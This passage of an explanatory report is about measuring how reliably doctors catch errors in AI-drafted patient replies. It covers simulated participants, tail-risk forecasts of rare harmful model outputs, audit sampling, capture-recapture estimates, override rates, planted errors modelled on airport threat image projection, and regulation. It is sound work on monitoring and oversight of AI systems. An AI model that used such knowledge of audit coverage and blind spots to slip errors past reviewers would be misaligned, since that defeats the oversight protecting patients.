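| | People | GPT-4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 88.2% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Average steps per completed task | 10.4 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Points of confusion per person or run | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Together, the ten people identified ten points where a user might go wrong, and the language models identified three in 16 runs. Some people went wrong because they misremembered where they had seen a function. The language models could hardly make this mistake, because the system gave them a record of every earlier screen and decision.

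The results improved when Zhong and colleagues asked the models to rate how confusing each screen was while working through the app. In all six runs, these ratings predicted which screens had confused people. The odds that people found a screen confusing were 2.2 to 7.5 times as high if the model had flagged it. When the models rated the same screens in isolation, their ratings predicted human confusion significantly in only two of six runs. So asking a language model where people will struggle can work better than observing where it struggles itself. But confusion ratings may not reveal when a doctor will miss an error in a fluent draft, because the doctor usually isn't confused.

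### How simulated participants differ from real ones

Other comparisons found a similar lack of human error. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, had GPT-4.1 predict where people would first click on a screen to complete a task, and compared its predictions with the choices of 3,431 people across 12 studies. Its most popular choice matched that of the real participants in 71% of the tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53%. People chose an average of 9.0 different elements per task, compared with 5.4 in the simulation. The simulation lacked the clicks that people made because they had misunderstood a label.

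A designer who wants to know what most users will do might be satisfied with 71%. The simulation is much less useful for finding rare failures, which are among the unusual choices it leaves out. Kuric and colleagues are affiliated with a company that runs a user-testing platform, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their data come from real design projects.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers who asked an AI agent for help with online orders. Across tasks grouped by difficulty, the agent's success rates with American participants and with simulated users differed by an average of 15 percentage points. The gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from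 67% to 76%.

The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who was responsible:

| Cause of the failure | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | 28 | 18 |
| The AI agent | 11 | 22 |
| Both | 5 | 1 |
| Something else | 1 | 4 |

With real customers, most failures came from misunderstandings or incomplete instructions on the human side. The simulated customers followed their instructions more precisely, which made the agent look like the main problem. An oversight study that relied on simulated doctors could similarly lead the team to improve the AI when the problem is how doctors check it.

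Zhong and colleagues cite a more encouraging result from an earlier system, SimUser, which identified 80% of the usability problems that human participants had found. Like Faulkner's figures for 15 users, this percentage leaves out the problems that no participant found.

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, reports a correlation of 0.94 between simulation ability and scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so newer models may do better. But Kuric and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4.1 with the newer GPT-5.2 did not make the clicks meaningfully more human. A stronger model also knows more medicine and will catch more errors, which makes it a worse stand-in for a tired doctor overseeing an AI, unless it can deliberately imitate a less attentive reader.

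### Why thousands of runs are not thousands of people

If a simulated doctor reviews 3,000 wrong drafts and catches every error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the miss rate, but this bound applies to the simulation, not to real doctors. If the language model is better than doctors at spotting missing instructions, more runs will not reveal the difference.

Extra runs of one language model, like repeated reviews by one doctor, add very little information, and the model isn't a member of the population that the team wants to study. Kuric and colleagues planned to combine several runs of each simulation but dropped the idea when three trial runs produced almost the same results. Describing the participants in detail and making the model's output more random did not help much either.

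Boredom is especially hard to reproduce, because a language model that starts afresh with each draft has not spent the afternoon reading 200 correct ones. The team can tell the model that it is tired and trusts the AI, but the miss rate will depend on how the team words that instruction. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like humans reproduced human biases, but in most cases failed to match how mental load affected those biases in people. They came closer when the instructions explicitly mentioned the biases, though the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence. If a team has to describe automation bias to its simulated doctors, it cannot claim to have discovered that bias through the simulation.

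Misplaced trust also depends on how people learn from experience. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) reports that language models made choices that resembled people's overall but reacted much more strongly than people to the most recent outcomes. A simulated doctor with this tendency might become suspicious after one wrong draft and trust the drafts again after two good ones, whereas the students Manzey and colleagues tested checked more carefully for two hours after an early error.

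The objection is weaker for cognitive models, because their builders can include lapses and fatigue explicitly and fit them to human data. Language models can still help the team choose which errors to test. If a simulated doctor misses an error, the team can try that error on a few real doctors, and if they all catch it, the team has lost only those sessions. An error that the simulated doctor catches tells the team very little about real doctors, so the team should keep that condition in its plans.

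### Testing the simulation on new errors

A simulation can replace human participants only if it predicts how often people miss errors that its builders did not use to build or tune it. A simulation can easily reproduce the results it was tuned to, so matching them is little evidence that it can predict others.

A team might collect 60 seeded errors and give the builders the human results for 40 of them. The remaining 20 should include a kind of error and a working condition that do not appear among the 40. The builders submit a predicted miss rate for each of the 20 before seeing the doctors' results. The team then checks whether these predictions are more accurate than a simple guess, such as using the average miss rate of the first 40 for every new error.

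The simulation has to predict how often people miss each error, as well as which errors they miss most. If people miss three errors at rates of 20%, 40% and 60% and the simulation predicts 1%, 2% and 3%, the correlation is perfect but the predictions are 20 times too low.

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) came fairly close to such a test. People answered 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot. The researchers then trained a language model on part of the conversations to imitate the users. The training raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26 on questions left out of the training data. Data from people working with the chatbot seem necessary, because predicting how well people would do with the chatbot from how well each did alone gave a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63.

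Their participants were online workers answering exam questions, so the result does not show that a simulation can predict what doctors miss in AI drafts. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators matched human ratings of AI conversations better than models given only instructions. But predicting ratings is not enough, because a doctor who overlooks a dangerous omission may rate the draft highly. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) reports that, in an experiment with 30 people, GPT-4o's judgements lacked depth and could not accurately simulate people's behaviour.

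Validating the simulation takes many people. If ten doctors review an error and three miss it, the exact 95% interval for the miss rate is 7% to 65%, so very different predictions would all seem to fit. With 50 doctors and 15 misses, the interval is 18% to 45%. Testing 20 errors this way takes 1,000 reviews, far more than a typical validation study provides. This might be worthwhile for a manufacturer that will reuse the simulation for many versions of a product. Even then, a simulation that accurately predicts miss rates near 30% may not accurately predict rates near 1%.

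### Extrapolating from the worst cases observed

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, have a method for estimating the risk of the AI's own errors before those errors appear in testing. Because the same prompt can produce different outputs, they consider each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produced a good answer once may still have a 1% chance of producing a bad one.

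For the message tool, a team could generate many drafts for each of 1,000 stored messages and calculate how often each message leads to a dangerous omission. It would then look at the worst messages. Let p be the probability that only one message in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the score

−ln(−ln p)

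rises in a straight line with ln n once n is large. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. In practice, the line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds:

| One message in | −ln p | Chance of a dangerous omission |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (observed) | 6.9 | 0.1% |
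| 1,000 (observed) | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 13% |

The team has never seen a message with a risk above about 1%, but it can expect one with a risk of around 13% among the next 100,000 messages.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on harmful chemical and biological instructions, among other behaviours. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sample size and model in the same experiment, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an ordinary test that found no failures would give no forecast.

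The method assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones, so it could fail if the clinic starts treating a new group of patients. It also depends on only ten values, which may not come from far enough into the tail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses risk estimates for individual prompts to forecast the worst risk among untested prompts.

The same approach would not work for human misses. A language model can respond to one message hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier responses, but a doctor who has seen a draft once will remember it. The team could instead show each draft to many different doctors, but Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts in one experiment, and matching that would take at least a million reviews. The results would also mix differences between drafts with differences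 between doctors.

So this kind of forecast helps estimate only one of the two factors in the failure rate, the AI's error rate. In the weighting example, the miss rate in ordinary conditions could be from 0.1% to 17%, so even if the team knew the AI's error rate exactly, the failure rate in those conditions would still be uncertain by a factor of more than 100.

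## Monitoring oversight after release

After release, doctors can review more drafts in a morning than a validation study covers in total, and they meet AI errors at the natural rate. But unlike in a test with seeded errors, no one knows in advance which drafts are wrong. A wrong reply that a doctor has sent looks the same in the logs as a correct one until someone checks it or a patient comes to harm.

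Real use also includes people and conditions that a sample of 20 tends to leave out, such as the one doctor in 50 who misses every error. It lasts long enough for habits to change, unlike a two-hour session.

### Auditing a sample of replies

Suppose doctors in several hospital groups use the same product to review 200,000 drafts a month, and oversight fails in 1 of every 10,000 reviews, or 20 times a month. If auditors check a random 2% of the reviews, the probability that their sample includes none of the 20 failures is 0.98^20, or 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that it includes at least one. If the auditors recognise only half of the failures they look at, their chance of finding at least one drops to 18%.

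A month of audits that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that failures are rare. With 4,000 reviews audited, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.075%, which would allow 150 failures a month. Longer auditing can provide much stronger evidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 reviews without a failure, which is far too many for a study with 20 doctors but takes about eight months with these audits. The auditors would have to be reliable, and the manufacturer could not replace the model during that time.

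A team that knows where failures are likely can find them sooner. Suppose 5% of the reviews are high-risk and contain 12 of the 20 failures. A review might be high-risk because, for example, the patient reported a new symptom and the doctor replied without opening the chart. The table shows three ways to allocate the same 4,000 audits. The last column gives how many failures a month could still be occurring among ordinary reviews if the auditors found none there.

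| High-risk reviews audited | Ordinary reviews audited | Chance of including a failure | Ordinary failures still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3,800 | 33% | 150 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 94% | 280 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 570 |

As auditors concentrate more on high-risk reviews, they find more failures but learn less about the other reviews. Splitting audits evenly between high-risk reviews and randomly chosen ones seems a good default. Dropping the random audits altogether would be unwise, because the list of high-risk conditions includes only those somebody has already thought of.

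The team then has to weight the results. Suppose the audit in the bottom row finds four failures, all in high-risk reviews. The auditors checked 3,000 of 10,000 such reviews, so each failure they found represents about 3.3, and the estimate is about 13 a month. Dividing four by 4,000 and applying that rate to all 200,000 reviews would give 200 failures a month, about 15 times the weighted estimate. A single failure among the 1,000 ordinary reviews checked would add 190 to the weighted estimate, so the figure can jump from one month to the next even if the true failure rate stays the same.

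### How an auditor can tell that a reply was wrong

Marcus Schabacker, who heads the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, questions how much protection a nominal human check provides. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), his example was a clinician who glances at an X-ray that an AI has already interpreted. A hospital can require the glance without learning how often clinicians catch serious errors. It has to decide what the clinician should check and how to audit the check.

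The most direct check is to have a second doctor review the case independently. This doctor should read the patient's message and chart, then write down what the reply must contain before seeing the AI's draft or the reply that was sent. If they read the draft first, its fluency can lead them to miss the same omission the first doctor missed.

Doctors also often disagree with one another. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, had three clinicians answer the same 40 partly synthetic patient messages, then measured how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means no edits are needed, the average was 0.24. Agreement was especially poor on contingency plans, such as telling a patient to call if she feels dizzy. Some clinicians thought these plans burden patients more than they help. An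 auditor who counted every departure from their own preferred reply would find a failure in almost every message, so auditors need written rules on what makes a reply dangerous, like those for scoring seeded errors.

Patient outcomes are more objective, but they arrive late and are hard to interpret. The dizzy patient might recover despite the wrong advice, or might faint for an unrelated reason. A hospital could reasonably choose high-risk reviews for the auditors by searching its records for emergency visits within two weeks of an AI-drafted reply. This would not give a miss rate, because most missed errors do no visible harm. Few manufacturers could supply their own outcome data. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices had links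 to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

Complaints are free to collect, but they are the hospital's least useful source of information about dangerous omissions. A patient will notice if a reply gives the wrong name for her medication, but she has no reason to complain about a kind, clear message that leaves out an instruction she did not know she needed.

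### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Auditors miss errors too, but a hospital can estimate how many they miss by having two auditors check the same drafts separately. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. Together they find 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different errors.

The second auditor found 18 of the first auditor's 30, or 60%. If the second auditor catches 60% of all errors, then the 24 they found must be 60% of the total, and the total is 24/0.6 = 40. The general formula is

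total errors = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

About 40 − 36 = 4 errors therefore escaped both auditors. Even if every assumption holds, the total could be anywhere from the 36 already found to about 45.

The same calculation works when the first reviewer is the doctor using the product. The auditor has to see the original drafts without knowing what the doctor changed. The errors the auditor finds take the place of seeded errors. If doctors corrected 18 of the 24 errors that the auditor found, their estimated miss rate is 25%, with an exact 95% interval of 10% to 47%. The auditor has to review many drafts, however, because at an AI error rate of 1 in 200, a batch with 40 errors contains about 8,000 drafts.

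The formula assumes that an error one auditor misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is too low. Suppose the drafts also contain 20 omissions that neither auditor would notice. The true total is then 60 errors, 24 of which both auditors missed, but the counts of 30, 24 and 18 stay the same, and so does the estimate of four missed errors. Two doctors from the same department, with the same training and habits, are likely to have this problem. So is an AI auditor built on the same language model as the drafting tool. Pairing a doctor with a pharmacist should help, although auditors who specialise in different errors overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

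An organisation that has two people confirm each biometric match under the EU AI Act could estimate, at almost no extra cost, how many false matches both people accepted, provided that it records both verdicts and the second person does not see the first person's verdict.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors reject or correct an AI's output. If they override only wrong drafts, then:

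override rate = AI error rate × (1 − miss rate)

Two very different situations can produce the same number:

| The AI is wrong in | Doctors catch | Drafts overridden | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 draft in 200 | every error | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1 draft in 20 | 10% of errors | 0.5% | 4.5% |

With 200,000 reviews a month, the second product would let through 9,000 errors, yet a dashboard would show the same override rate for both products. A manager who saw the rate fall after a software update could conclude either that the new model is better or that the doctors have stopped reading.

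A high edit rate is also hard to interpret, because doctors change correct drafts too. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that their best models would save clinicians about 25% of their edits, while using a colleague's reply as the draft would save 24%, so much of the editing reflects personal preference. Counting only changes to medical content would help, but someone would have to sort the changes.

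Override rates are still useful for deciding where to audit. If most doctors override 2% of drafts, only about 1 in 25,000 doctors with similar patients would override none of 500 by chance. But if the typical rate is 0.5%, even a doctor who overrode every wrong draft would have an 8% chance of overriding none of 500 drafts in a month.

### What 146,000 conversations cannot measure

The Dartmouth study appears to offer the kind of evidence that small tests lack. Seegmiller and colleagues started with 610,000 portal messages from 2020 to 2024 and extracted 146,000 conversations from 10,105 patients. Each conversation paired a patient's message with a clinician's written reply.

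According to the paper, the hospital network was not an early adopter and the team could not use its models on live messages, although Dartmouth's own account gives the impression that the portal was already using AI to draft replies. Clinicians had written the replies in the records, and the researchers generated AI drafts afterwards for comparison. They used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and built three test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest. Software then matched each sentence of the clinician's reply against the AI draft to estimate how much a clinician would have to add or delete.

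No clinician in these records accepted or rejected an AI draft, so the miss rate could not be calculated from them even with ten times as many conversations. To measure oversight, a hospital has to keep the original draft and the reply that was sent, and get an independent judgment of whether the draft was wrong, at least for a sample.

The study provides some evidence of how often the AI itself fails. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth describes a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who had constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might require some adjustment in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A team planning an audit could reasonably treat messages that call for a follow-up question as high-risk.

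### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long measured how well screeners catch rare targets on the job by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, a method called threat image projection (TIP). The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace its principles to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

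Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. The system holds a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items, with each item shown from four angles.
2. It projects one of these images, at a random position, into 2.9% of the bags that a security officer (a screener) inspects.
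3. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the item was a projection.
4. If it was, the screener has to inspect the same bag again without the false item. If it was not, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The system logs each projection as a hit or a miss.

Screeners know the system is monitoring them. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise them based on their results.

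Over four years, the system recorded 1.2 million projections for 728 screeners. The average hit rate rose over the whole period but was below 90% for the first two and a half years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which recruits tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. In the 1,184 tests that the researchers analysed, screeners found 79% of the items.

Screeners whose TIP hit rate was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues conclude that TIP is a valid way to compare screeners or follow performance over time, but they warn that a screener who finds 90% of the false items will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones. An earlier study by other researchers found a moderate correlation between TIP and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

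TIP also produced about 1,000 observations for every covert test, enough to detect gradual changes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which TIP data showed that screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. It first dropped by 2% and then declined faster as the shift went on.

Judging individual screeners takes a lot of data. In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences between them. By the last half-year, it took 189 projections to reach the same reliability, and more than half of the screeners had seen fewer. By then, so many screeners were scoring near the maximum that the results could hardly distinguish them.

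### Objections to threat image projection

Some of the false items are easy to recognise as false. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners considered about a third of the images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could make the system less effective. Screeners may also remember images they have seen before, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of the library each year. The data cannot show whether the hit rate rose because the screeners became more skilled or because they remembered the images.

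TIP also makes screeners see apparent weapons more often. This is partly deliberate, because the projections are meant to counter the prevalence effect and keep screeners alert. The measured hit rate therefore describes people who see an apparent weapon in about 1 bag in 34. Unlike a laboratory test with too many errors, TIP runs all the time, so a real bomb would reach a screener under the same conditions as the projected ones. The hit rate would be misleading only for an airport that did not use TIP or had switched it off.

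The feedback can mislead screeners who almost never see a real threat. Once the system indicates that a suspicious item is not a projection, they may wrongly assume that the bag is harmless. Buser and colleagues therefore want airports to continue covert tests, which remind screeners that some threats are real.

The data don't include false alarms because the system counted only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners reject many bags for good reasons, such as a bottle over 100 ml. Another version of TIP shows complete images of bags prepared in advance. Airports can check these images for realism and include harmless bags to measure false alarms.

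### Planting errors in AI-assisted work without harming anyone

In the mammography study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists did not notice that 100 known cases had been added to their normal queue. A hospital could do something similar by replacing a correct AI draft with one that contains a known error. This is more dangerous than adding a mammogram, because a real patient is waiting for the reply and would receive the error if the reviewer missed it.

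The software would have to hold every reply that began as a planted draft, whatever the doctor did to it. When the doctor pressed "send", the screen would reveal the planted error and show the AI's original draft, and the doctor would write the real reply from that. This step corresponds to the second look at the bag. The doctor would have to review the original draft properly, since it could contain an error of its own. It is safest to keep planted drafts in a part of the system with no connection to the patient portal, so that a software fault blocks the reply instead of releasing it.

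Even if the system holds the reply, a doctor who reads that the patient should continue reducing her steroid might change a prescription or phone her. Planted errors should therefore be able to reach the patient only through the reply, and the system should reveal the error as soon as the doctor leaves the message to do something else. It must also keep the false text out of the patient's chart, where a colleague could act on it, and out of any data used to train the next model.

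Urgent messages are a harder problem, because even a short delay could matter and a miss does the most damage. The hospital could invent patients for these messages, at the risk that doctors notice an unfamiliar name and realise the patient isn't real. For an AI agent that proposes commands on a computer, the planted command would have to run on a copy of the system.

Hospitals can plant errors in only a small share of drafts. If the hospitals in the earlier example altered 1 draft in 1,000, they would plant 200 errors a month. If the AI is already wrong in 0.5% of drafts, this would raise the share of wrong drafts to only 0.6%, so doctors would have little reason to become more suspicious. If doctors missed 40 of the 200 planted errors, the miss rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26% as long as the reviews are roughly independent. No validation study of ordinary size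 comes close to this precision.

The result still applies only to errors like the planted ones, and it gives little information about individual doctors, because a doctor who received one planted error a week would need almost two years to receive 100. Hospitals would do better to tell doctors about the scheme beforehand and to use the results to improve the product rather than to discipline anyone.

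### What incident reports contain

The FDA collects reports of medical device problems in a public database called MAUDE. The reports come from manufacturers, distributors, healthcare facilities and volunteers, according to *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 analysis of FDA databases. Each report names the device, classifies the event as a malfunction, injury or death, and describes what happened.

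These reports can alert a manufacturer to a kind of failure nobody had imagined, but they cannot give a failure rate. The FDA cautions against using MAUDE to calculate how often events occur, partly because many go unreported and the database does not record how often people use each device. Oversight failures are probably even less likely than other problems to appear in it, because a doctor who has not noticed an error cannot report it. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to change the reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, according to 24x7's *AHA urges FDA adopt risk based oversight AI enabled medical devices*. In August 2026, ECRI (2026) extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors, and by November it had begun to receive reports.

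Even when a report exists, it may not make clear whether a person trusted the AI too much. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) tried to identify overreliance among the 1,339 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that covers all kinds of AI. They used three language models to classify each incident from its title and description, and counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models classified as involving overreliance.

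One of the researchers then classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models agreed on 78, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The models' precision (the share of their positives that were right) and recall (the share of true cases they found) were both 70%.

The recall figure is probably too high for the whole database, for the same reason that an unweighted audit is misleading. The published table implies that the models labelled 37 of the 100 sampled incidents as positive, compared with 11% of the database. Of the other 63, the researcher classed 11 as overreliance. If the same share holds for all 1,192 incidents that the models rejected, they missed about 200 cases and correctly found about 100, so recall is roughly a third. This calculation is shaky because the paper reports 50 positives in the sample, which does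 not match the table. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend their labels only for describing trends.

The incidents are still a good source of ideas for seeded errors. In one, lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that an AI had made up. The error was found because the other side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look up citations, but nobody has a similar reason to check a doctor's reply to a patient.

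### Rules on monitoring and reporting

In the United States, the FDA's plans for monitoring AI devices are mostly still drafts and consultations. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes draft guidance saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release. The FDA published its draft on managing AI devices over their whole life in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the draft was still not final in October 2026 and that the FDA had made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months.

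The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to divide monitoring between human reviewers and automated tools, among other questions, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers' groups replied that existing quality-system rules are sufficient, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Later, in August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI that covers monitoring after release, among other topics. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

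The most practical step so far is a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Two weeks earlier, Schabacker had said that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the method, but gave no timetable. The project would miss an opportunity if it measured only the AI's accuracy and not how often clinicians catch its errors.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them, or within ten days if someone has died. For medical devices that EU device law already covers, the Act as adopted in 2024 limits this reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves other incidents to device law.

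Articles 72 and 73 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The later dates for Article 14, December 2027 and August 2028, do not automatically apply to them, because they belong to a different chapter of the Act. The amended Article 113 sets the dates, so providers should check it before assuming that they have extra time.

Neither Article 72 nor Article 73 requires a provider to estimate the miss rate. Serious incidents under Article 73 involve actual harm, such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights, so a wrong reply that does no damage does not count. A provider could comply fully with Article 73 without knowing that doctors were missing half of the AI's errors. The monitoring plan under Article 72 is the natural place for audits and planted errors, if the provider chooses to include them.

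Whatever the law requires, a hospital has to decide beforehand who will act on a bad result. Schabacker urges buyers to settle who has that authority, and Health Data Management distinguishes between overriding the AI in a single case, suspending it across a unit, and deciding that it is safe to switch on again. If an audit finds that doctors are missing half the dangerous drafts, the person who receives that result should be able to turn off the drafting tool the same day.

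## Combining the evidence to decide on release

A study of a few dozen people cannot establish a low failure rate by itself. A team can strengthen the evidence by combining the study with what it already knows and by releasing the product in stages, with audits. But after a small study with no misses, the estimated miss rate may depend more on the team's earlier beliefs than on the study. A staged release protects patients only if the team decides beforehand which results would halt it.

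### Adding earlier knowledge to a small study

In Bayesian updating, the team describes what it believes about the miss rate before the study as a probability distribution, the prior, and combines this with the results to get an updated distribution, the posterior. A common choice of prior for a rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has a mean of a/(a + b). It works roughly like a record of a earlier misses and b earlier catches, so the team updates it by adding the new results:

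posterior mean = (a + misses) / (a + b + trials)

Suppose 30 doctors each review one wrong draft and all of them catch the error. The table shows what three teams with different priors would conclude. Each team considers it 95% likely that the true miss rate is below its upper bound.

| Prior | Mean before | Mean after | Upper bound before | Upper bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.8% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
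| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 2.5% | 28% | 7.4% |
| Beta(1, 1), all rates equally likely | 50% | 3.1% | 95% | 9.2% |

The first two teams saw the same 30 doctors, but their estimates differ by a factor of three, only because their priors differ. The team with the Beta(1, 99) prior learned almost nothing from the study because it was already nearly certain that misses were rare. After 300 reviews without a miss, the two means would be 0.25% and 0.32%, so a team that could recruit 300 doctors would have little need for a prior.

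The team therefore has to justify its prior with evidence. Suppose 4 of 40 doctors missed the error in a test of an earlier version. The new version has a different model and a different screen, so the team gives each old review a quarter of the weight of a new one. This gives one miss and nine catches, or a Beta(1, 9) prior. At the same weight, a Beta(1, 99) prior would require 400 earlier reviews with only four misses. The weight is a judgement, and a manufacturer has an interest in setting it high. Ideally, the team would fix the weight before the study and also report the result for a sceptical prior.

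### Nuclear control rooms

A team with no earlier tests could base its prior on expert predictions. The nuclear industry has tried this for control room operators and checked the predictions against real crews.

Before approving a new control room, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews a test called integrated system validation. In conference material from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021), John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory defines it as a performance-based test of whether hardware, software and personnel together meet requirements and support safe operation. Trained operators are scarce, and *Novices as models of expert operators* describes how the NRC also has college students perform simplified versions of the tasks to get samples large enough for statistics.

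Guidance for the NRC uses four kinds of validity to justify generalizing from a test to real operation. Roughly, the simulator must represent the plant, the measurements must represent the performance that matters, the test must be well designed, and the statistics must support the conclusion. Recruiting more crews helps mainly with the statistics. Idaho National Laboratory recommends spreading validation over the design process instead of leaving it to the end, much as device makers do with their design tests.

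Risk assessments of nuclear plants also need an estimate of how often operators will fail, which analysts get from human reliability analysis. They break an emergency into the actions operators must take and judge what will help or hinder each one, such as the time available or the clarity of the instruments. They then convert these judgements into a human error probability.

The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports a large test of such predictions on a full-scale simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews each handled an easy and a hard version of two kinds of emergency. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at each action. The study was blind. The crews did not know the scenarios, the staff analysing their performance did not know the predictions, and the assessors reviewed the predictions before learning how the crews had done.

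One of the hard scenarios closely resembled overseeing a faulty AI. The plant had lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the procedure told crews to start emergency cooling once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. But two of the three gauges were stuck slightly above 12% while the real level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start the cooling. Some crews had the level trends on display but were so absorbed in restoring the water supply that they did not question them.

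*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that, even without the highest and lowest estimates, the predicted failure probabilities for a given action differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100 in one kind of emergency and about ten in the other. Many teams also underestimated how likely crews were to fail at the hardest actions. In one of these, 7 of the 14 crews failed to find and isolate a leaking steam generator after the radiation indicators had stopped working.

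No method was consistently cautious, so a regulator could not ensure cautious estimates by requiring a particular one. Some analysts correctly identified what would make an action difficult but did not raise their probabilities of failure to match. Most also assumed that a crew that failed once was more likely to fail again, but every crew that started the emergency cooling too late to keep the steam generators from running dry still started it before the reactor core was damaged.

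The researchers could not estimate the low failure probabilities precisely from the crews' results either. They started with a prior that assumed very little, in one version Beta(0.5, 0.5), and updated it with those results. With this prior, the 90% interval for an action that all 14 crews complete is 0.014% to 12.6%, which spans about three orders of magnitude. For an action at which 7 of 14 fail, the interval is 29% to 71%. The researchers used the intervals rather than the means because the means depended heavily on which weak prior they chose.

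They relied more on what they saw the crews do. They ranked the actions by difficulty using the number of failures, the near-failures, and how far a crew had missed the time limit, so two actions at which no crew failed could rank differently. A team testing an AI could rank its seeded errors in the same way, as long as it remembers that doctors who overlook an error often show no difficulty.

These results make a confident prior hard to defend if it rests only on expert judgement. For example, a Beta(1, 99) prior implies that the chance of a miss rate above 10% is about 1 in 34,000, but experts at Halden often disagreed by a factor of ten or more when using established methods on well-documented tasks.

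### Whether likelihood should count at all

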